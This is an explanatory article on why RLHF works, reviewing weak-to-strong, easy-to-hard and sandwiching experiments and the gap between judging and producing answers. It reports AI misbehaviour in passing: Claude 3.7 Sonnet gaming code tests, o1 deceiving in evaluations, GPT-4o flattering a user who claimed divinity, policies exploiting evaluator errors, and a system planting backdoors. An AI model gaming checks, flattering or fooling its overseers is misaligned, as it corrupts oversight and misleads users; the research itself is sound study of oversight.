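# Weak-to-strong, easy-to-hard and sandwiching experiments as tests of why RLHF works

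## What is the claim that RLHF works because evaluators judge better than the model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that evaluators rate highly. Developers mainly use it on language models after pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. RLHF is one of the steps that turn it into an assistant. Most people first encountered a model trained this way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

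Researchers have not agreed on why RLHF works as well as it does. One explanation is that the evaluators, both the people who rate answers and the models that learn to imitate their ratings, still judge well enough that a model gains more by improving its answers than by fooling them. If so, RLHF should get worse as models overtake their evaluators. Rather than wait for that to happen, researchers build smaller versions of the situation. Some train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Others supervise a model only on easy tasks and test it on hard ones, or ask non-experts to oversee a model that knows more than they do while experts check the result. This last design is called sandwiching, because the model's ability sits between that of the non-experts and the experts. Other studies use reinforcement learning to train a model against a judge weaker than itself.

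### How RLHF works

The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The person only had to recognize a good backflip, not write a formula for one or steer the robot's joints.

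For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a basic recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect comparisons: a labeler sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and chooses one. On these choices they train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r, the score. The score has to predict the labelers' choices through this formula:

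P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, a comparison Christiano and colleagues make. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons, which amounts to making the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

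The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective is:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy, and π_ref the model before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want. If the policy is optimized too strongly against the reward model, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

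This objective has an exact solution, and it is worth a look because it shows where protection against a bad evaluator could come from:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct and one wrong but well phrased, and the evaluator mistakenly scores the wrong one a point higher. If the starting model gives the correct answer 80% of the time and β is 1, training lowers that to 60%. If β is 0.2, the same mistake lowers it to 3%. If β is 1 but the starting model is right 99% of the time, it is still right 97% of the time after training. An evaluator's mistake therefore does little damage if it is small, if the starting model very rarely produces the answers it favors, or if a high β limits how far training moves the model. Real training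 does not reach the exact solution, but the competing explanations of RLHF's success differ in which of these conditions they rely on.

### The evaluator's advantage

The evaluator-advantage explanation says that evaluators tell good outputs from bad ones reliably enough that a model gets more reward by improving its outputs than by misleading evaluators. The evaluators need not be excellent. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their raters answered at random 10% of the time. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, puts agreement between labelers at only 70 to 80% for the prompts on which OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Scattered mistakes largely cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons, but training moves the policy toward mistakes that most evaluators share. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after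 which the model warmly validated a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that overweights supportive answers can reinforce such behavior. The evaluators' advantage was therefore incomplete even with models that most of them could follow.

The claim also has two readings, which differ on what happens once the policy becomes more capable than its evaluator, the case the experiments study. On the capability reading, the evaluator spots flaws because it is better at the task than the policy, so RLHF should run into trouble at about the time the policy overtakes it. On the verification reading, even a less capable evaluator can keep its advantage, because judging an answer is easier than producing it. How much more capable the policy can become before that advantage disappears depends on the task.

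In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the verification reading an explicit assumption of their research plan. They assumed that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." If this holds, they reasoned, users can train systems to solve tasks that the users could not solve themselves. They allowed for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it, but they thought evaluation becomes easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. How far the assumption holds is disputed.

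Four years later Leike, by then working at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), listed the same principle among five reasons for optimism. He wrote that it gives "assisted humans" an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators". This claim is limited to humans who have AI help and are about as smart as the model, so it doesn't cover evaluators who have fallen far behind. Leike also gave the capability reading in the same essay. He wrote that AI systems were not yet smarter than people, so the successes so far were wins "on easy mode", and that at some point models "will learn to fool our human evaluators".

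*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experimental paper in this area, also opens with a version of the claim, that RLHF is "very effective when human evaluators can tell if model behavior is good or bad". This gives a condition under which RLHF works but leaves open whether the condition is the reason it works. It also fits either reading of the claim, as does the paper's example of what could go wrong. A superhuman model writes a million lines of very complicated code, and no human can tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The evaluator is less capable than the model, and the code is also hard to check.

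Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, grants that today's models behave well, but uses the capability reading to argue that this is little evidence about whether the same methods will work later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) argues that overseeing a system less smart than yourself should not be that hard, because you can read what it did, establish the truth and correct it. Current models are "still safely in the regime where we can understand what they're doing". Some transcripts are long enough that help from another model speeds up the reading, but only their length makes them difficult. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) still wrote of "easy mode" in January 2026, because people could read and understand the models' outputs.

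A reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, does not settle whether it judges "well enough" for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce stronger language models. The paper proves that a reward model of any accuracy can score the policy's likely answers so similarly that the training objective is nearly flat and reinforcement learning has almost no gradient to follow. A policy trained on a poor judge can therefore turn out badly either because it learned to give bad answers that the judge scores highly or because it barely changed. The evaluator-advantage explanation predicts only the first failure, and telling the two apart requires a gold label, a trusted measure of quality that the judge has no access to.

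### Two other explanations

The first rival explanation credits pretraining. Language models come "preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", as Leike puts it, including knowledge of what people prefer and value. Feedback then teaches the model little and only indicates which of its existing abilities people want it to use. Burns and colleagues extend the argument to weak supervisors. A model that can write complicated code should also be able to judge whether that code follows the instructions, so a supervisor can draw out this ability without having it. The modest amount of feedback in early RLHF supports this explanation. According to Leike, InstructGPT took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and the gain in human preference scores matched that from a more than hundredfold increase in model size. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information,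 so the comparisons amount to at most about six kilobytes, which seems too little to teach the model what a good answer is.

Lambert defends a broader form of this idea, which he calls the elicitation theory. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by improving only the later stages of training, with most of the pretraining unchanged. This is good evidence that pretrained models have unused ability, but it does not show that the evaluator's quality is unimportant. Lambert also expects the theory to hold mainly for lighter training recipes, since leading developers now spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

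Another weakness of the pretraining explanation is that a model that has learned what is true or good from human text has probably also learned what human raters tend to approve of. Where raters share the same mistakes, their feedback fits what raters approve of better than it fits what is true or good. Burns and colleagues raise a closely related worry about their own experiments. Future models will probably represent human behavior very clearly, which would make a human evaluator's errors easier to copy than a small model's errors are now.

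The other rival explanation is that models haven't been optimized hard enough to expose the evaluators' errors. Developers penalize drift from the starting model, and they can stop when quality starts to suffer. Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is itself a learned model. If this explanation is right, evaluators could be fairly poor without the damage becoming visible. Compute figures make this plausible. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 147,000 GPU hours for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used for pretraining. R1 also learned largely from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer, so little of even that training relied on human judgment.

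Reinforcement learning has since become heavier, and the evidence Leike reports is mixed for the rival explanation that RLHF works because the training is gentle. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning did behave worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations. Reinforcement learning continued to scale up during 2025, yet automated audits rated newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as better aligned. Leike attributes the improvement at Anthropic to fairly simple changes in training. This counts against gentleness as the full explanation, since measured misbehavior fell while training pressure rose. However, the people making those changes could read what the models wrote, which they would have relied on if the evaluator-advantage explanation is right, and the audit scores came from a language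 model acting as judge.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, and Leike endorses two of them in his 2022 essay. But they imply different results when the evaluator falls behind the model. The predictions in the table follow from each explanation, though its supporters have not always endorsed them. Studies with weak labels usually measure the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. PGR is the fraction of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong ceiling that the student closes. The strong ceiling is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

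| Kind of study | Evaluator advantage: capability reading | Evaluator advantage: verification reading | Pretraining supplies the concepts | Training has been too gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | The student mostly copies the supervisor's errors; PGR drops toward 0 as the capability gap grows | PGR follows the accuracy of the labels, whatever the supervisor's size | The student clearly beats its supervisor, most of all on subjects it knows from pretraining | The student does well early, then slides toward the supervisor's errors as training continues |
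| Easy-only supervision | Good results end soon after the tasks exceed what the evaluator can do | An evaluator trained on easy tasks still ranks hard answers well, better than a policy trained on them solves hard tasks | Hard-task scores come close to those after training on hard tasks | Little to predict with correct labels; errors appear if a policy trains hard against an evaluator that has seen only easy tasks |
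| Non-expert oversight | Non-experts accept the model's confident mistakes and do no better than the model alone | Non-experts who can question the model or read critiques do better than they or the model would alone | Most of the joint success comes from the model, and careful oversight adds little | Non-experts cope with an ordinary model and do worse with one trained to win their approval |
| Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge | The judge's score rises while true quality falls, soon after the policy overtakes the judge | True quality keeps rising past that point where answers are easy to check | Even a weak judge improves a strong model, which loses little later | The amount of optimization, more than the capability gap, decides when quality turns down |

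Several possible results would not help decide between the explanations, because all of them allow for these results. A student can slightly outperform its supervisor, because random errors in the labels partly cancel when the student fits one rule to many of them. True quality can rise at the start of training against a weak judge. It can also fall eventually, given enough optimization, since Lambert's point about learned rewards applies to strong judges too. And everyone expects good results when the evaluator is still well ahead of the model.

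Experiments are most informative when they vary one factor and hold the others fixed. If quality starts to fall much sooner when researchers widen the capability gap but keep the amount of optimization the same, the evaluator's ability matters. If widening the gap has little effect, but lowering β at a constant gap makes quality fall sooner, RLHF worked mainly because the optimization was gentle. The formula for the exact solution suggests that both should have some effect, so experiments need to measure how large each effect is. To distinguish the two readings of evaluator advantage, researchers can keep the gap constant and compare tasks whose answers are easier or harder to check. They can test the pretraining explanation with a supervisor that makes consistent errors. If the student corrects those errors on familiar subjects but copies them on subjects absent from its pretraining, the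 difference would be hard to explain by the quality of the evaluator, which is equally bad on both.

The kinds of study also differ in how much of the claim they can test. A student trained on a fixed set of labels can copy the mistakes in them, but it cannot discover new errors in the evaluator's judgment, because the labels were made before it produced anything. Reinforcement learning can find such errors because it makes any answer that scores well more likely, including answers that score well by accident. A high PGR is therefore fairly strong evidence that pretraining supplies the concepts, but much weaker evidence that a policy would not exploit its evaluator's errors. In sandwiching studies, people interact with a live model, but unless their judgments are used to train it, nothing pushes it toward answers they wrongly accept. Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge does push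 the policy toward such answers. Even then, a policy that keeps improving is evidence against the evaluator-advantage explanation only if the judge was so far behind that the evaluator's advantage was gone.

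## Is judging an answer easier than producing it?

The verification reading depends on judging an answer being easier than producing it. Leike makes the broadest case for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and his clearest examples come from computer science. A Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Finding one in a large network can take enormous computation, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

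Leike finds the same asymmetry in everyday life. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers compare smartphones they could not build. Companies judge their employees' work in a fraction of the time it takes to do. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

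That last figure is less impressive than it looks because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree about 62% of the time. Committees that share a bias can also agree and both be wrong. Reviewers are about as expert as authors, so their success suggests that checking takes less time, not that a less able person could do it. Fans and shoppers are better examples of weaker evaluators, but fans can look at a scoreboard and shoppers can try out a phone. When buyers have no such check, the market often fills with poor products, as in Leike's example of nutritional supplements, which few people can test without a laboratory.

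### The objection from easy cases

A common objection is that the intuition that judging is easier than producing comes from a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is weak evidence about problems in general. People also tend to delegate work they can check, which biases everyday examples in the same way. Outside that sample, the asymmetry can reverse. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

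Defenders of the intuition reply that an evaluator doesn't have to settle every case. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches high. If the pile is barely over six inches, the customer needs precise instruments to confirm it, but can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. In RLHF, this would mean giving a low score to every answer the evaluator cannot follow.

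The reply works if whoever supplies the answer is honest. An adversary will look for an answer that seems fine and isn't, so the evaluator has to be right about every answer the adversary might find. This is why writing a secure program can be easier than showing that someone else's program has no security holes. People who think judging is easier respond that a hole is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so people could have one AI system search for holes in another's work and check only its reports. That helps a lot, but confirming the reported holes doesn't show that there are no others.

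Leike accepts that adversarial answers may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would approve the code. Reinforcement learning can turn a policy into such an adversary without any malicious intent. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strongly training pushes the policy to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and how many mistakes the evaluator makes.

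### Is a reward model easier to learn than a policy?

If judging is easier than producing, a model should learn to judge from fewer examples. That could explain why RLHF with a separate reward model usually gives better results than training the policy directly on human comparisons, even though the reward model is trained on the same comparisons and contains no other information about people's preferences. The most common direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

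*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gains nothing over training the policy directly on the preference data. Any policy can also serve as a reward model if each answer is scored by its log probability, log π(y|x). If reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring functions, and optimization is exact, both methods produce the same policy.

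In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that the two-stage route, which trains a reward model first, produced better summaries than training directly on the comparisons. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts, and gave both routes the same starting model, comparisons and optimizer. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of pairs labeled by the reward model added almost nothing, which is evidence against the idea that the extra data simply made optimization easier.

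One proposed explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning over direct training is that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. The comparisons are enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Direct training has to search all policies with the same limited data.

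If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one experiment, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes the policy's job nearly as simple as the judge's. The two-stage route then improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. To predict that score exactly, a reward model would have to memorize the reference summary for every post, and a model that had done so could also write it out. The two-stage route did not raise this score, even though there was room to improve, since another round of direct training raised it slightly.

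These are good tests because the hypothesis predicted their results and could have been wrong. They have two flaws. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and the preferences for them came from GPT-4o rather than people. A more direct test of weak evaluators used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. However, the models ranged only from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, a difference of at most about fivefold, and picking from a handful of samples is a mild form of optimization.

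Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. Swamy and colleagues had found that a model ranks unseen answers less accurately when its score comes from its own answer probabilities than when a separate layer outputs the score. They thought this was because the probability-based scorer has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues proved that it can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them. Such a model scores an answer as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while raising the probability of a correct answer by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 5 and the starting model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model can rank every correct answer above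 every wrong one and still produce a correct answer only about once in seven million attempts.

Razin and colleagues also showed this in practice with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and Hamiltonian cycles. After training, the probability-based scorer told real cycles from false ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but it could not produce a single correct cycle. They attribute the usual weakness of such scorers to a reliance on particular words. In one test, they trained models to prefer replies that agree with a statement, then paraphrased the replies. Reward models with a separate scoring layer still ranked every pair correctly, while the probability-based ones ranked only about 2% correctly.

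This removes one piece of support for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but does not undermine the experiments with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may still explain why two-stage training gives better policies. Their cycle experiment is unusually direct evidence that a model can judge answers it cannot produce, at least when it has learned from correct labels and nobody has chosen the wrong answers to fool it.

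### Better models make less visible mistakes

A model can also check its own answers without any special training. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much accuracy on grade-school math problems changes when a model filters its answers this way. One method, which had the model reason before giving a verdict, did not change the accuracy of a Qwen-1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved only 11% of the problems. It raised the accuracy of the six larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, by 1.6 to 4.1 points, with no steady trend by size. Another method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.4 points and lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's by 5.6, so the measured change depends heavily on how the model checks its answers.

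The case where evaluator and policy are different models matters more for RLHF. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and then called it correct or incorrect, without seeing the gold label. The researchers recorded the share of correct answers each verifier accepted (a) and the share of wrong answers it rejected (b).

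These two numbers give a simple measure of the evaluator's advantage. Suppose the policy earns 1 when the verifier accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns a on average and a wrong one earns 1 − b, so the reward for being right is:

a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

A perfect verifier gives a value of 1, and one that guesses gives 0. Below 0, training would favor wrong answers.

Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, which lowered a, while b followed no clear trend. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

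The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected b, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of the correct answers from both, in line with the high rates Zhou and colleagues report, the reward for being right would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. The two Qwen models may miss some of the same errors, which would exaggerate this drop, but b fell when stronger models wrote the answers for nearly all verifiers and in all three subjects.

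Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong models make fewer of these. When a strong model does make a mistake, such as overlooking a case, the rest of its solution tends to follow consistently from that mistake, so the verifier detects no error. None of these models had been trained against the verifiers. Their wrong answers became more convincing because the models got better at reasoning.

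A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve the problems. On hard math problems, accuracy leveled off at about 65%, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally, so a correct answer would earn only 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one. On hard verbal reasoning problems, verifiers did worse than chance. When Zhou and colleagues used verifiers to filter answers from strong generators, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. This last result fits neither the capability reading, which would predict a clear benefit from a better evaluator, nor the verification reading, which would predict that checking still works.

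Combining several weak verifiers is one possible remedy. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap differently, as the share of questions for which a model produces at least one correct answer among many, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one, so a large gap means checking works badly. They pooled the scores of 33 reward models and judges, giving more weight to those that seemed more accurate, and used them to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model.

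Their method needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, because it estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. This estimate assumes that the verifiers make mistakes independently. Strong models' coherent errors probably violate that assumption, since an answer with no visible flaw is likely to fool many verifiers at once.

### Questions of fact

A bare fact has no steps to check. Someone who doesn't know a country's capital can neither name it nor confirm another person's answer without looking it up, so judging is easier only for people or models that partly know the fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could state it. With more training, they could usually do both.

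Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognize facts with little coverage, and they could do both for facts with plenty of coverage. They were clearly better at recognizing facts than stating them only when coverage was in between. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. That is 84% accuracy at checking, but guessing already gets half of such questions right. On the measure above, where guessing counts as zero, its checking score is 0.68, a smaller lead over the 50% it got when giving the score itself.

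Plausible mistakes were harder to reject. When checking past music charts, the models were worse at spotting a wrong song if it had held the same position the week before or after than if it was another song from the top ten. After Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts, the open models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A second evaluator may not catch such mistakes either. Both companies' models were more than 90% accurate on stock prices, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict.

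### Where a weaker evaluator could still lead

An evaluator can be furthest below the producer in skill and still judge well on tasks where the answer contains the evidence needed to check it. Checking a proposed Hamiltonian cycle, for example, takes the same skill however capable the system that found it. A program such as Lean can also check a formal proof line by line, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly. Evaluators can sometimes make a harder task checkable in this way by asking the producer for more evidence. It is hard to tell whether a large number is the product of two primes, but easy once the producer supplies the primes. An explanation in ordinary language gives less protection because it can be coherent but wrong, the kind of error that Zhou and colleagues' verifiers failed to notice.

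A weak evaluator can also guide a system when the outcome is visible, as with the simulated robot's backflip, but only if it is safe to wait for that outcome. Leike points out that nobody should run code that may contain a trojan just to see what it does, and rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that a lack of tasks with safe feedback of this kind could make alignment research harder to automate than research on making AI more capable.

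The evidence from summaries is more tentative. Small reward models were good enough to choose among a larger model's summaries, but we can't infer much from this about how well they would work if a policy trained against them for a long time.

A weaker evaluator would probably lose its advantage on long chains of reasoning and on facts it has not learned. If checking a solution mostly means solving the problem again, that advantage should end about where the capability reading predicts. Tools can delay this. With a search engine, for example, the evaluator can look up facts instead of recalling them, but it then has to judge the sources.

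The outlook is worst for "fuzzy tasks". In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues define these as tasks with no clear evaluation criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Adding raters would not help much, because their errors are biased in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many such tasks, so automating it could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong. Leike is more hopeful, because progress in several areas of alignment research is measurable. But he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning. If so, those tasks may be a poor test of whether better oversight methods can help.

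## What happens when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels?

If RLHF works only because evaluators are better at the task than the model, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels should end up about as good as the weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI started this line of experiments in 2023, and most later studies copy their design. A small language model stands in for human evaluators, and a large one for a future model more capable than people. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure how much worse the large model performs when trained on the small model's labels instead.

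### Three training runs

For each task, the researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of the data, using correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It labels the other half, making some mistakes, and a large pretrained model, the strong student, learns from those labels alone. Finally, another copy of the large model learns from correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling. With all three models scored on new questions, the formula for PGR is:

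PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and it exceeds 100% if the student beats the ceiling.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, so the students had not been through RLHF. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

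Burns and colleagues turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. One dataset asks whether a given answer to a science question is correct. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of the student, whereas the capability reading predicts that it will fall as the gap between student and supervisor widens.

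On chess puzzles, PGR did fall as the student got larger, for any given supervisor. The student had to find the best move in a position after training on the supervisor's attempted solutions to 50,000 puzzles. PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in compute, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

The third task is the closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues took the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models and had the student predict which of two replies a person preferred. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. A wide capability gap cannot fully explain these low scores, because they occurred even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

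### Attempts to recover more of the gap

Burns and colleagues also tried several ways of getting more out of the same weak labels. The most successful on language tasks was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Instead of the weak label alone, the student trains toward a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, but the student leans toward calling it correct. With α at 0.75, the highest value in the study, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student to disagree with its supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, it did slightly worse than training on the supervisor's labels alone.

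These gains probably don't come from tuning to the test, since Burns and colleagues held out the largest model and about half of the language datasets while developing their methods. However, the loss did depend on outside information, namely that the datasets were balanced, because it rounded the student's answers so that half of each batch counted as correct. This made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few.

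"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles. The weak supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one, with two intermediate models before the final student. With bootstrapping, the student's accuracy kept rising as the gap in size between supervisor and student widened, whereas it leveled off when the student trained directly on the weak supervisor's labels. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences. These results matter because some alignment researchers hope to supervise very capable models through a similar chain.

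An extra round of training on the replies themselves did help with preferences. Before seeing any weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of both replies in each comparison, without being told which one people preferred. PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels was highest brought PGR to 30 or 40%, but a real supervisor would not have those labels. The replies may also have given the student some hidden help, since people or stronger models could have written them.

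### A steady PGR can hide a growing shortfall

PGR measures a share of the gap, so it can stay the same while the student falls further short of what it could do. The number of points still missing is:

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student with a ceiling of 80% and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 50% scores 70%, which is 10 points below its ceiling. A more capable student with a ceiling of 95% and the same PGR scores 77.5%, which is 17.5 points below its ceiling.

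In practice, students with nearly the same PGR can fall short of the ceiling by very different amounts. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter student with two supervisors. On science questions, PGR was 46% with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 45% with a more accurate 1.8-billion-parameter model. But the student trained with GPT-2 fell 15.5 points short of the ceiling, while the other fell only 5.3 points short.

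The shortfall can grow even as PGR rises. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used the same 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor to train two students to classify Amazon reviews. PGR was 30% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 50% for the 14-billion-parameter one, yet the shortfall grew from 3.1 to 4.7 points. The upward trend in Burns and colleagues' language results is therefore encouraging about how much students can recover, but it does not show that larger models lose less performance when trained on weak labels.

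PGR also doesn't account for how good the student was before training. On chess puzzles, some students that learned from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model with no fine-tuning. A student can have a positive PGR because it beats its supervisor, even though the supervisor's labels made it worse.

### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments in 2024 with models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters supervised Llama 3 with 8 billion. On four of the 25 datasets, all the models were almost perfect, so there was little gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

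The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The improvements over plain training were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues saw large benefits only when the gap between supervisor and student was wide. EleutherAI's student was 16 times the size of its supervisor, which is a compute gap of about 250-fold by the group's rough rule that compute grows with the square of a model's size.

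The confidence loss does not always help, even when the gap between supervisor and student is wide. Lang and colleagues tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student scored 65.9% after plain training, a point above its supervisor, but only 62.2% with the confidence loss. With the better supervisor, the loss raised the student's score from 80.9% to 82.5%. One plausible reason is that the loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, which is harmful if the weak labels have already made those predictions poor.

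EleutherAI tried other ways to rely more on the student's own knowledge. It had students relabel their training data, then trained fresh copies of them on the new labels. It also removed weak labels that conflicted with patterns in the student's internal activations. Neither method helped consistently. EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

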